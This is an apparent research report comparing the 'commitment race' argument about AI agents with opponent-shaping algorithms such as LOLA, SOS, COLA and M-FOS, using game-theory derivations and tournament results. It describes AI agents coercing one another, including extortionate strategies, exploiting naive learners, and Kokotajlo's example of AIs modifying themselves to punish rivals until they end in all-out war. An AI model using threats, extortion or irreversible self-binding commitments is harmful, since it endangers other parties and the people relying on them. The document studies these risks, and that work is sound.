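# Do contests between learning-aware AI agents reproduce commitment races?

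## Commitment races, opponent shaping and how to compare them

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so all of them commit earlier, and knowing less, than would be best for them jointly. The idea comes from work on how advanced AI systems might bargain with or threaten one another. Opponent shaping comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. A shaper is a learning agent that chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns. It can often steer the outcome in its favour against an agent that lacks this foresight. When two shapers meet, each may be trying to make the other give way, which looks much like a commitment race. This resemblance is only weak evidence that such contests reproduce commitment races, so comparing the two requires precise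 definitions of both.

A commitment is a restriction on one's own future behaviour that others can observe or predict and that is hard or impossible to undo. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among AI systems, distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, such as legal contracts, which need the consent of several parties. It also distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. Races arise over unilateral commitments because nobody has to wait for consent. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. Problems start when several agents have this ability and make incompatible commitments.

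### Why agents would hurry to bind themselves

Kokotajlo (2019) set out the argument in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research). The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. It does not matter to such an agent how its present options came about. If someone has maliciously arranged things so that refusing a demand would have worse consequences than accepting it, the agent accepts.

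Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both bullies and cowards. They threaten others when they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate, and they give in to credible threats because resisting would be worse for them. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior. For example, a consequentialist will refuse to hand over lunch money to a bully if paying once would invite much more bullying later. But that concern may not be enough if the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little.

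Between two such agents, the order in which they commit determines who gets what. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The same logic applies to dividing a pie and to threats, which the target can escape by credibly committing first never to give in. Kokotajlo adds that repeated play need not remove the advantage. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that repetition can sustain many different equilibria, which are outcomes that no player can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. Something still has to determine which equilibrium the players reach.

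In this argument, an agent moves "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own choice, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other and makes choices on its own timeline. Suppose one AI system is ten years older than another but has not committed to anything. If the younger system commits before learning anything about the older one, and the older one then learns of that commitment, the younger system has moved first.

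The race harms the agents in it because it pushes them to commit while they are still ignorant. An agent has a good reason to wait, since with more time it could learn more and choose a better commitment. But it also has a reason to hurry, because once it learns what others have committed to, it will tend to conform. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot to each other or stopping and taking the larger share. Both do better if the game continues, yet each wants to stop just before the other does. Sometimes agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

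In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. Both solutions are respectable ways to divide the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

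A made-up case shows how the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose that any deal giving the first AI up to 5 units leaves the second with 10, and that each further unit for the first reduces the second's share by 2. The most either can get is 10. The Nash solution gives the first AI 5 and the second 10, for a product of 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 6⅔. If each AI has adopted the norm that happens to favour it, the first insists on 6⅔ and the second on 10. No deal satisfies both, even though each may be asking only for what it considers fair.

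Kokotajlo does not present such disasters as the default, and describes the claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". Kokotajlo considers the objection that ruinous threats and costly fights are rather rare among people, and replies partly that software can alter its own code, which would make drastic and lasting commitments much easier and more credible than they are for humans. A second objection is that any agent able to see the danger would avoid it. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early leads agents to do so before they are wise enough to see the danger.

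The argument depends heavily on the other side being a coward in Kokotajlo's sense. If the other agent rejects lopsided demands even when doing so leaves it worse off, an agent that commits first to such a demand gains nothing and can lose a lot. Refusing in this way is one proposed way out of commitment races. Another is the kind of advance agreement studied in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which leaves every player better off however the game then goes.

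### Two games

Nearly all the evidence on shapers comes from very small games, two of which matter most. The payoffs below come from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), with the row player's payoff listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Defect | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
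|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Straight | 40, 0 | -30, -30 |

The tables differ only in the cell where neither player gives way, but that cell determines whether a player's best move depends on what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 10 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 10 each when they could have had 30. In Chicken, a player does best by swerving if the other goes straight and going straight if the other swerves. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in pure moves, each with one player on 40 and the other on 0, and the players disagree about which they want.

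Suppose one player leads by fixing its move, and the other then chooses its best response. In Chicken, a leader that commits to going straight gets 40, because the follower prefers swerving for 0 to crashing for -30. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower defects whatever the leader does, so the leader's best move is to defect too and get 10, the same as it would get without leading. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, a leader can commit to a rule for rewarding and punishing the follower. Some of these rules amount to extortion, because they make cooperation the follower's best reply while giving the leader the larger share of the gains.

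### Learning without foresight

A learning agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing moves, and the policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Write θ_A for the parameters of agent A and V_A(θ_A, θ_B) for the payoff A can expect when A and B play their current policies. A naive learner improves its own payoff step by step and treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed. Its update is

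θ_A ← θ_A + δ∇V_A

where ∇V_A, the gradient, is the direction in which A's own parameters would have to move to raise A's payoff fastest, and δ is the learning rate, the size of the step.

The simplest case has one parameter per agent, the probability of cooperating or swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma the gradient is -10 whatever the other agent does, so a naive learner steadily becomes more likely to defect. In Chicken, if the other agent swerves with probability p, swerving earns 30p on average and going straight earns 70p - 30. The gradient is the difference, 30 - 40p, so a naive learner becomes more likely to swerve when p is below three quarters and less likely when p is above it.

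When both agents in Chicken learn this way, any gap between their probabilities widens by a factor of 1 + 40δ at every step, until one agent always swerves and the other never does. In Hutter's simulations with richer policies, one naive learner also ended up always going straight and the other always swerving, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which agent swerved. So a head start can decide the outcome even when neither agent is trying to exploit it.

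In repeated games, an agent's parameters are often five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. These probabilities define a policy that stays fixed from round to round until the agent updates it. An agent could therefore be stubborn by playing a policy that never gives way or by refusing to update its policy, but only refusing to update resembles throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken.

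Policies with five probabilities can express tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Naive learners mostly fail to find it. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player -1 a round and mutual defection gives each -2. The pairs finished with an average of -1.98 a round.

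### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA after the paper's title, changes what the agent tries to maximise. A naive learner asks how well it does against B as B is now. A LOLA agent asks how well it will do after B has taken its next learning step:

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B)

Here ∇V_B is the direction in which B would move its parameters to raise its own payoff. The look-ahead rate η is the size of the step that A expects B to take, which need not match B's real learning rate. When η is zero, the expression reduces to V_A(θ_A, θ_B) and the shaper becomes a naive learner. Hutter points out that setting η far above B's real rate amounts to looking several of B's steps ahead.

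A's parameters enter this expression in two places. They determine how A plays, and they affect ∇V_B, because the policy changes that would raise B's payoff depend on what A is doing. When A adjusts θ_A to raise the whole expression, it accounts for both effects. It may accept a worse payoff against B's present policy if doing so moves B's next step in a direction that benefits A. Earlier methods predicted the other agent's next step and looked for the best reply to it, whereas LOLA also tries to change that step.

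To do the calculation, A needs to know B's parameters and payoffs and assume that B takes naive learning steps. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, objected that this assumption is false whenever two LOLA agents meet, and that LOLA is short-sighted because it shapes only the next few steps of B's learning. Their alternative, M-FOS, belongs to a second family of shapers, which learn to shape by going through many episodes of another agent's learning.

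M-FOS works on two levels. On the lower level, the two agents play an episode of the ordinary game, and then the other agent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses. On the upper level, a "meta-policy" chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode based on what happened. In the small matrix games, this repeats for 100 updates. The training algorithm then adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total payoff over the whole sequence, and the process starts again with fresh opponents. M-FOS does not need a formula for how the other agent learns. It finds by trial and error which sequences of policies lead the other agent to behave in ways that benefit the shaper, and early losses are acceptable if later gains outweigh them.

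*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the design. Its agent, SHAPER, is a single neural network whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of a trial, which is a full sequence of episodes. The memory holds what has happened in the current episode, which SHAPER needs to reward and punish the other agent, and how the other agent's behaviour has changed across episodes, which reveals how that agent is learning. The Good Shepherd, a simpler method, has no such memory. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimising one fixed policy that shapes learners but does not itself learn once deployed. That makes it the closest of the shaping methods to a leader in the strict sense.

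The division into two families is rough. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) separates algorithms that make assumptions about how the other agent learns from those that treat the whole problem as a game over many episodes. Lee and colleagues also list methods that shape the other agent by estimating how much it values its options, or by using rewards tied to its returns.

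### Four conditions for a commitment race

The conditions below are this report's reading of Kokotajlo's argument, which Kokotajlo does not present as a list. They are separated so that evidence about learning agents can be applied to each one.

1. Leading pays. An agent that fixes its policy and leaves the other to adapt gets more than it would have got otherwise.
2. An agent can hold a stance. Having taken a position, it does not abandon it as soon as abandoning it would bring a better payoff.
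3. There is pressure to bind early and in ignorance. The advantage goes to whoever binds before learning what the other will do, so waiting to find out is costly.
4. Clashing stances persist. If both agents hold out for the leader's share, the bad outcome lasts and neither of them backs down after a short while.

Leading does not help in every game. Khan and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that cannot adapt has to play the three moves at random, because its opponent will learn to beat any other fixed policy. Leading gives a clear advantage in Chicken but none in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

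A contest can meet some of these conditions without the rest. If leading is an advantage and one side can hold a stance, the result may be plain exploitation, with neither side hurrying. If clashes occur but soon end, the harm is temporary and falls well short of the lock-in that worries Kokotajlo. A high rate of crashes in Chicken does not by itself establish a race, because two agents can also crash when each has a wrong model of the other and neither is under pressure to act early.

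### Why the two might match, and why they might not

The case that opponent shaping resembles a commitment race starts with the fact that both depend on an agent that adapts to the other. Kokotajlo's coward finds out what the other agent has committed to and chooses its best response. A naive learner does much the same in small steps, taking the other agent's current policy as given and moving towards a better response. By the gradient worked out above, a naive learner in Chicken moves towards swerving against any opponent that goes straight more than a quarter of the time, so an opponent that keeps going straight teaches it to swerve. Hutter draws the parallel directly, comparing a learner's move towards going straight unconditionally to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

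Another similarity appears when both agents use LOLA. Each computes its update as though the other were a naive learner that will follow its lead. *COLA* (2022), which tries to fix this inconsistency, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Two agents that both take the leader's role, each unaware that the other has done so, are much like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at once. Kokotajlo's agents, however, stay ignorant because finding out would take away their advantage, whereas a LOLA agent is wrong about its opponent because its designers wrote the assumption into the update rule. The rule also doesn't reward the agent for acting early.

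There are two broader reasons for doubt. First, learners keep revising their policies, and nothing in the LOLA update stops the next step from undoing the last one. Second, self-interest works against a clash. When both agents in Chicken are going straight, the naive gradient for each is 30 in the direction of swerving. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can't get it back, but further learning can reverse a learned tendency to go straight, so experiments are needed to show whether that tendency works as a commitment.

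The other reason is that a shaper needs information about the agent it is shaping. In a commitment race, ignorance can protect an agent that commits, because a rival commitment it never learns of cannot influence it. But a shaper cannot tell which way to push another agent if it knows nothing about how that agent learns. Foerster and colleagues partly measured the effect of having less information in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

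Shapers of the second family weaken this contrast because they can gather much of their information in training. DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses its opponents' payoffs and policies only while it is learning how to learn. The update rule is then frozen, and in play it uses only the agent's own experience and payoff table. The agent still adjusts its policy to each opponent, but the rule for doing so was fixed before it knew anything about that particular opponent. This is closer to Kokotajlo's picture of binding in ignorance than anything in LOLA is.

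## Why steering another learner can mean refusing to yield

When both drivers in Chicken are going straight, the naive gradient pulls each of them towards swerving with a strength of 30. A shaper's update contains the same pull plus two other terms. In some games those terms are large enough to cancel or reverse the pull, and then neither driver swerves.

### The three parts of a shaper's gradient

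A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will have after B's next naive step. For small look-ahead rates, Hutter splits the gradient of that payoff into three parts:

∇_A V_A + η (∇_B V_B)(∇_B ∇_A V_A) + η (∇_B V_A)(∇_A ∇_B V_B)

The subscript on each ∇ shows whose parameters vary. The first term is the naive gradient. The second, the anticipating term, adjusts A's direction for B's next move by multiplying B's expected step by the effect of B's parameters on A's naive gradient. The third, the shaping term, multiplies what A gains when B's parameters move by the effect of A's parameters on B's step.

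In a clash, both extra terms can favour holding out. If B is about to back down, the anticipating term reduces A's incentive to do the same. If A's firmness also makes B back down faster, the shaping term adds a reward for being firm.

Published algorithms differ in which terms they keep. Foerster and colleagues left the anticipating term out of the original LOLA to focus on shaping. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues restored it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). They also studied an older rule, which they named LookAhead, that has the naive and anticipating terms but no shaping term.

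### Two riders facing opposite ways

Letcher and colleagues invented a game in which shaping does visible damage. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their payoffs are

V_A = -(x + y)² + 2x

V_B = -(x + y)² + 2y

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the last term rewards each of them for pedalling forwards. Write s for the sum x + y. The total payoff is then 2s - 2s², which is highest at s = ½, where it equals ½. (Hutter completes the square in this formula and prints the constant as 1/8, where it should be 1/2.)

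Each naive rider has a gradient of 2 - 2s, so two naive riders come to rest at s = 1, with a total payoff of 0. A LOLA rider also takes account of the other's next step. A expects B to change y by η(2 - 2s), which would bring the sum to

s′ = (1 - 2η)s + 2η

If A adds one unit to x, it expects s′ to rise by only 1 - 2η, because it expects B to give up 2η of ground in response. Pushing forwards therefore looks cheaper to A than it is, and A's gradient becomes 2 - 2(1 - 2η)s′. B makes the same calculation about A. Setting the gradient to zero gives the point where both stop:

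s = (1 - 2η + 4η²) / (1 - 2η)²

At η = 0 this is the naive result, s = 1. At η = 0.1 the riders stop at s = 1.31 with a total payoff of -0.82, and at η = 0.25 they stop at s = 3 with a total of -12. As η approaches one half, s grows without limit.

At s = 1, only the shaping term, which equals 4η, pushes both riders forwards. The naive term is zero, and so is the anticipating term, since neither rider expects the other to move. Letcher and colleagues coined the term "arrogant" for this behaviour, which leaves both riders worse off. In 300 training runs with η = 0.1 and the first-order form of LOLA, the riders' payoffs averaged -4/9 each. That agrees with the first-order resting point, s = (1 - 2η)/(1 - 4η), which is 4/3 at this rate.

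The same push works against a rider who really is naive. At s = 1 the LOLA rider still has a reason to push harder, the naive rider gives way at each step, and the LOLA rider's payoff keeps rising. The trouble arises when both riders use LOLA, because each assumes the other is naive and will give way.

### When neither driver backs down

The tandem game has no crash, so Chicken is the closer test. The results below are a direct calculation from the payoffs given earlier, not an experiment. It assumes a single round in which each driver has one parameter, its probability of going straight, and knows the other's probability and payoffs. Call these probabilities p for A and q for B. A's expected payoff is

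V_A = 30 + 10p - 30q - 40pq

A's naive gradient is 10 - 40q, and A expects B to take a step of η(10 - 40p). Putting that step into A's payoff and differentiating gives the LOLA gradient:

10 - 40q + 800η + 3200ηp

When both drivers are certain to go straight, this equals -30 + 4000η, with 1200η coming from the anticipating term and 2800η from the shaping term. Learners with different update rules therefore stop yielding at different look-ahead rates.

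| Update rule | Gradient when both go straight | Refuses to yield when η exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | -30 | never |
| LookAhead (naive + anticipating) | -30 + 1200η | 0.025 |
| Original LOLA (naive + shaping) | -30 + 2800η | 0.0107 |
| LOLA with all three terms | -30 + 4000η | 0.0075 |

Because the payoffs are in the tens, even a rate of 0.0075 makes A expect B's probability of going straight to drop from 100% to 77.5% in a single step. Above a rate of about 0.033, the predicted probability would fall below zero. Capping it at zero doesn't keep the drivers from crashing, because A then expects B to swerve for certain, and going straight against a certain swerve gives A a payoff 10 higher than swerving.

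Once both agents are going straight at a rate above 0.0075, each receives -30 every round and keeps going straight. The update does not take into account that the other agent failed to concede as predicted. A LOLA agent predicts the same concession again from the current parameters, so it holds out again.

A head start still matters at moderate look-ahead rates. Suppose η is 0.01 and A already goes straight every time. B's gradient is then -22 + 32q, where q is B's probability of going straight, so B moves toward a clash only if q is above about 69%. Below that, B learns to swerve and A gets the leader's share. At rates above 0.0375, B holds out wherever it starts. So at a moderate rate, the driver who first settles on going straight gains an advantage, much as in a commitment race, while at a high rate neither driver yields.

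### Simulated drivers

Hutter simulated a single-round Chicken with the same payoffs but richer policies. Each agent could predict the other's move and respond to the prediction, or choose without predicting. A policy had four probabilities, which set how often the agent predicted, how it moved after each of the two possible predictions, and how it moved without one. Pairs of identical learners took 1,000 gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, and Hutter repeated this 100 times for each look-ahead rate.

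At low values of the rate η, one agent always went straight and the other always swerved, as with naive learners. At higher values, the outcome depended on how the agents computed their gradients. With the exact gradient, two LOLA agents were most likely to both swerve over a middle range of η, which is better for them jointly than having one driver win. With the first-order version, which replaces the exact gradient with the three-part formula, both agents instead went straight at high η.

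The two versions can differ because Hutter's agents adjust log-odds, not probabilities. The log-odds can take any value, and a curve that flattens near 0% and 100% converts them into a probability. The first-order version ignores this flattening and extends the slope at the current policies in a straight line, so at a high look-ahead rate its payoff estimate can assume far more compliance from the other agent than is possible. The exact version evaluates the payoff at the predicted policy, where the curve limits the effect of a large step. In the calculation with bare probabilities, A's payoff is linear in q, so the two versions agree as long as the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1.

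Writing the policy in log-odds also changes the threshold for refusing to yield. In a one-parameter first-order calculation with log-odds, two drivers who each go straight 95% of the time refuse to back down only if η exceeds about 3.2. At 99% the threshold is about 76, because a driver so close to certainty barely responds to anything. The threshold of 0.0075 therefore applies to only one way of writing the policy, and it cannot be used to predict where Hutter's agents should start crashing. In both calculations, the pull towards swerving reverses.

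Hutter also ran a repeated version of Chicken, in which agents respond to the previous round instead of a prediction. Mutual swerving was more common than in the single-round game over a wide range of look-ahead rates. Conditional policies seem to help, since an agent can reward the other for swerving instead of outlasting it.

### Holding the shaping term back

Letcher and colleagues proposed a remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1. SOS recalculates this factor at every step using two tests. The first keeps the overall update from opposing the direction LookAhead would take. The second shrinks the shaping term towards zero as the naive gradient approaches zero, so that SOS agents can settle where naive learners would not move. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable points of this kind if it starts near one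 and its learning rate is small enough.

SOS worked as intended in the tandem game. Its riders settled at s = 1, and their payoffs averaged 0, compared with -4/9 for LOLA's riders. SOS also kept the main benefit of shaping. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, as LOLA agents did, whereas LookAhead agents mostly defected.

Yet in Hutter's Chicken, SOS agents with first-order gradients also ended up crashing at high look-ahead rates. With exact gradients, they never departed significantly from the naive outcome of one winner and one loser. Hutter traces the crashes to SOS's first test, which compares the update with LookAhead's direction rather than the naive one. If A expects B to back down far enough, LookAhead itself moves A towards going straight.

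In the one-parameter calculation, raising the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.03 switches an SOS driver from backing down to holding out. Both drivers are certain to go straight. At η = 0.01, the naive term is -30, the anticipating term +12 and the shaping term +28. LOLA adds all three, so a LOLA driver has a gradient of +10 and holds out. LookAhead omits the shaping term, so its gradient is -18. With the setting that both Letcher and colleagues and Hutter used, SOS lets the shaping term cancel at most half of LookAhead's gradient, which leaves -9, and the driver backs down. At η = 0.03, the anticipating term is +36 and LookAhead's gradient is +6. The shaping term now has the same sign as LookAhead's gradient, so SOS applies it in full and the driver holds out as firmly as a LOLA driver would. This doesn't contradict the convergence proof, which covers only small enough learning rates.

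Restraining the shaping term can also remove a useful refusal. In Hutter's simple ultimatum game, a proposer divides $10, either evenly or by keeping $8 and offering $2, and the responder can reject the uneven offer, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept $2, since $2 beats nothing. But the proposer only gains by making fair offers if the responder would accept the unfair one less than five eighths of the time. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate sometimes lowers its willingness to accept for this reason. An SOS responder never does, because with one parameter it has to move in the same direction as LookAhead, which here is always towards accepting.

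### Is a false belief to blame?

The arrogance may come from each LOLA agent's mistaken belief that the other is naive. Giving the agents better models of each other could test this. Foerster and colleagues defined a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that the other is an ordinary LOLA agent, and each higher order assumes an opponent one order below it.

In Chicken, one extra level can turn a shaper into a follower. Under the same assumptions as before, direct calculation gives a second-order driver in a clash a gradient of -30 + 4000η - 160,000η², which is negative at every look-ahead rate. The driver expects an ordinary LOLA driver with a rate above 0.0075 to hold out, so it gives way. Kokotajlo's coward is in the same position once it learns of a rival's commitment. The extra level didn't help in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either. Two LOLA agents scored -1.04 a round each, but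 when Foerster and colleagues matched a second-order agent with a LOLA agent, the second-order agent scored -1.17 and the LOLA agent -1.14.

Adding more levels does not always make the learners' steps converge. *COLA* proves that in the tandem game with η = 1, each added level makes the riders push harder. At s = 1, a naive rider's step is 0, a LOLA rider's is 4, a second-order rider's is 12 and a third-order rider's is 28, and the sequence never converges.

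The COLA algorithm therefore searches directly for a consistent pair of update rules, where each is the right shaping response to the other agent's actual rule. It trains two neural networks, one for each agent's update, to reduce the mismatch between that update and the one consistency would require. Economists have long studied a closely related condition called consistent conjectural variations, in which each player acts as its opponent conjectured. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023) gives conditions under which a class of continuous games has exactly one stable solution of that kind. COLA's equations, however, can have several solutions, even in the tandem game.

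The evidence about the false belief is clearest in the tandem game. The comparison below uses the exact LOLA formula and the stable solution of the two linear consistent ones in *COLA*. By direct calculation, the consistent riders settle at s = (1 + √(1 + 8η))/2, where their total payoff is -4η.

| Look-ahead rate η | LOLA: s | LOLA: total payoff | Consistent: s | Consistent: total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
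| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | -0.82 | 1.17 | -0.40 |
| 0.25 | 3 | -12 | 1.37 | -1 |

Correct beliefs remove about half the loss at η = 0.1 and most of it at η = 0.25, but the riders still do worse than two naive learners. *COLA* shows more generally that no linear consistent pair keeps more than one of the naive resting points at any look-ahead rate. In the experiments, the trained networks did not settle at those points either. Inconsistency had been the leading explanation for arrogance, but *COLA* concludes that shaping is arrogant even without inconsistency.

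Results in other games were more encouraging. In the ultimatum game, COLA was the only algorithm tested that reliably reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate, while every algorithm ended with the uneven split at a low rate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at a high rate, COLA agents learned a noisy approximation of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best possible total, whereas higher-order LOLA diverged. At a low rate, all the agents defected. The networks remained noticeably inconsistent in the prisoner's dilemma, so COLA's good result is only partly a test of correct beliefs.

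*COLA* also tests a harsher version of Chicken. Both drivers score 0 if they both swerve, a lone swerver loses 1 to the other driver, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. At a high look-ahead rate, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while COLA, higher-order LOLA and exact LOLA all swerved. Consistency alone doesn't explain this result, because exact LOLA swerved despite making the same false assumption as first-order LOLA. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, LOLA scored 643 on *COLA*'s measure of mismatch and COLA scored 0.03. In both this experiment and Hutter's, the crashes came from first-order gradients at high look-ahead rates.

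The approximation cannot be the whole explanation, since the one-parameter calculation produces a clash without it. A clash can also occur when both drivers have correct beliefs. Suppose both drivers in Hutter's payoff table go straight half the time, with a look-ahead rate of η = 0.0125, and follow the linear consistent rule, which is also the limit of higher-order LOLA at this rate. Each correctly expects the other to go straight 83% of the time after the next step. That expectation alone gives a gradient of -23, which favours swerving. But the shaping term adds 50, because each driver still gains from influencing the other's next step, so both become more likely to go straight. The sign can change at other look-ahead rates, and the cap on probabilities would alter the figures near certainty.

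Lee and colleagues point out that SOS and COLA need the same inside knowledge of the opponent as LOLA. Shapers trained over many episodes don't compute these three terms, so experiments are needed to find out whether they also refuse to yield.

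## What happened when shapers were matched against each other

Two tournaments have used the game of Chicken to test whether shapers trained over many episodes also refuse to swerve. In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each opponent it would face. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS and SHAPER against naive learners before matching them with other shapers.

An algorithm can do well in self-play, where it plays a copy of itself, but badly in cross-play, where it plays a different algorithm or a separately trained version of itself. Agents that learn together can settle on a shared way of playing, which agents trained apart have had no chance to do.

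### A crash worth -100

Lu and colleagues matched M-FOS, LOLA, M-MAML and a naive learner against each other in the harsher version of Chicken described earlier, where a lone swerver loses 1 point to the other driver and both drivers lose 100 in a crash. M-MAML learns an opening policy in advance and then updates like a naive learner. The others started from random policies. Each match lasted 100 updates, and the table gives the row player's average payoff.

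| | vs naive learner | vs LOLA | vs M-MAML | vs M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.00 | -0.97 | -0.27 | -1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | -85.96 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| M-MAML | 0.27 | -0.42 | -0.15 | -1.08 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | -0.94 | 0.86 | -0.01 |

In this game the two payoffs add up to zero unless the drivers crash, so the crash rate can be calculated from the scores. Two LOLA agents crashed about 86% of the time. In every other pairing the rate was below 0.2%.

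Lu and colleagues observed that LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update against most random policies. That earns it 0.94 against a naive learner, which swerves, but another LOLA agent doesn't swerve, and both do badly. How badly may depend on the settings. Lu and colleagues give the exact LOLA formula and a learning rate of 1, but exact LOLA swerved in the *COLA* experiment with the same payoffs.

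M-FOS agents rarely crashed into each other, but they had special training for this. Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS only with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents until all training was self-play. The resulting average score of -0.01 rules out frequent crashes but doesn't show that both drivers swerved, because a winner scoring 1 and a loser scoring -1 also average 0.

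The Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS cooperates perfectly in self-play and suggests that a world full of M-FOS agents would be as prosocial as possible. It leaves open whether two M-FOS agents could ever learn a bad equilibrium. The 2026 tournament suggests that they can if their training omits the self-play stage.

### Who gets to set the opening

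LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to -0.94, even though M-FOS had trained against it. Yielding made sense for M-FOS at these stakes. Suppose M-FOS could make LOLA yield by crashing for k updates, and then collect 1 point for each of the remaining 100 - k. Its total would be 100 - 101k, compared with -100 for yielding throughout. Crashing would therefore beat yielding only if LOLA yielded after one update, since crashing for two would bring M-FOS's total to -102.

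Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, and the result reversed. M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA -1.5. These scores imply a crash rate of about 0.5%, which lowered each agent's score by half a point. Without the crashes, M-FOS would have scored about 1 and LOLA about -1, the full payoffs for winning and for yielding. After a brief clash, LOLA yielded for nearly the whole match.

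This looks like a first-mover advantage because only the order of influence changed, while the algorithms and payoffs stayed the same. When M-FOS starts from a random policy, LOLA has already turned towards going straight by the time M-FOS can respond. When M-FOS sets its own opening policy, LOLA computes its first update against a policy selected for play against LOLA. M-FOS has then moved first in Kokotajlo's sense, because its policy affects LOLA before LOLA has made a choice.

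M-MAML differs from a naive learner only in how it starts, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the opening more cleanly. Against LOLA, the naive learner scored -0.97 and M-MAML scored -0.42. Against a naive learner, M-MAML scored 0.27, where a second naive learner would have scored 0. The opening helped in both cases, but M-MAML still did not beat LOLA.

The parallel with a commitment race is incomplete. M-FOS learned its opening through repeated practice against LOLA, so that opening was based on a great deal of information about its opponent, whereas Kokotajlo's agents rush to commit before they know much.

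### Shapers that had never met

The crash in Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken is much milder. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each pair of trained agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. The learners updated their policies between matches.

The entrants included M-FOS, SHAPER, DUOS and a naive learner. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* are LOLA-style learners that estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. The last entrant, Reciprocator, earns a bonus for returning the good or harm that others do to it. The table shows the row player's average payoff per round, and the final column excludes self-play.

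| | Reciprocator | Naive | DUOS | LOLA-OM | SHAPER | M-FOS | POLA-OM* | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | – | 2.69 | 1.83 | 2.36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| Naive | 2.08 | – | 1.74 | 2.34 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| DUOS | 2.48 | 3.51 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.65 | 3.18 | 2.54 | – | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| SHAPER | 3.29 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 0.23 | – | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
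| M-FOS | 3.23 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.06 | – | 0.15 | 1.34 |
| POLA-OM* | 2.83 | 3.87 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.09 | – | 1.34 |

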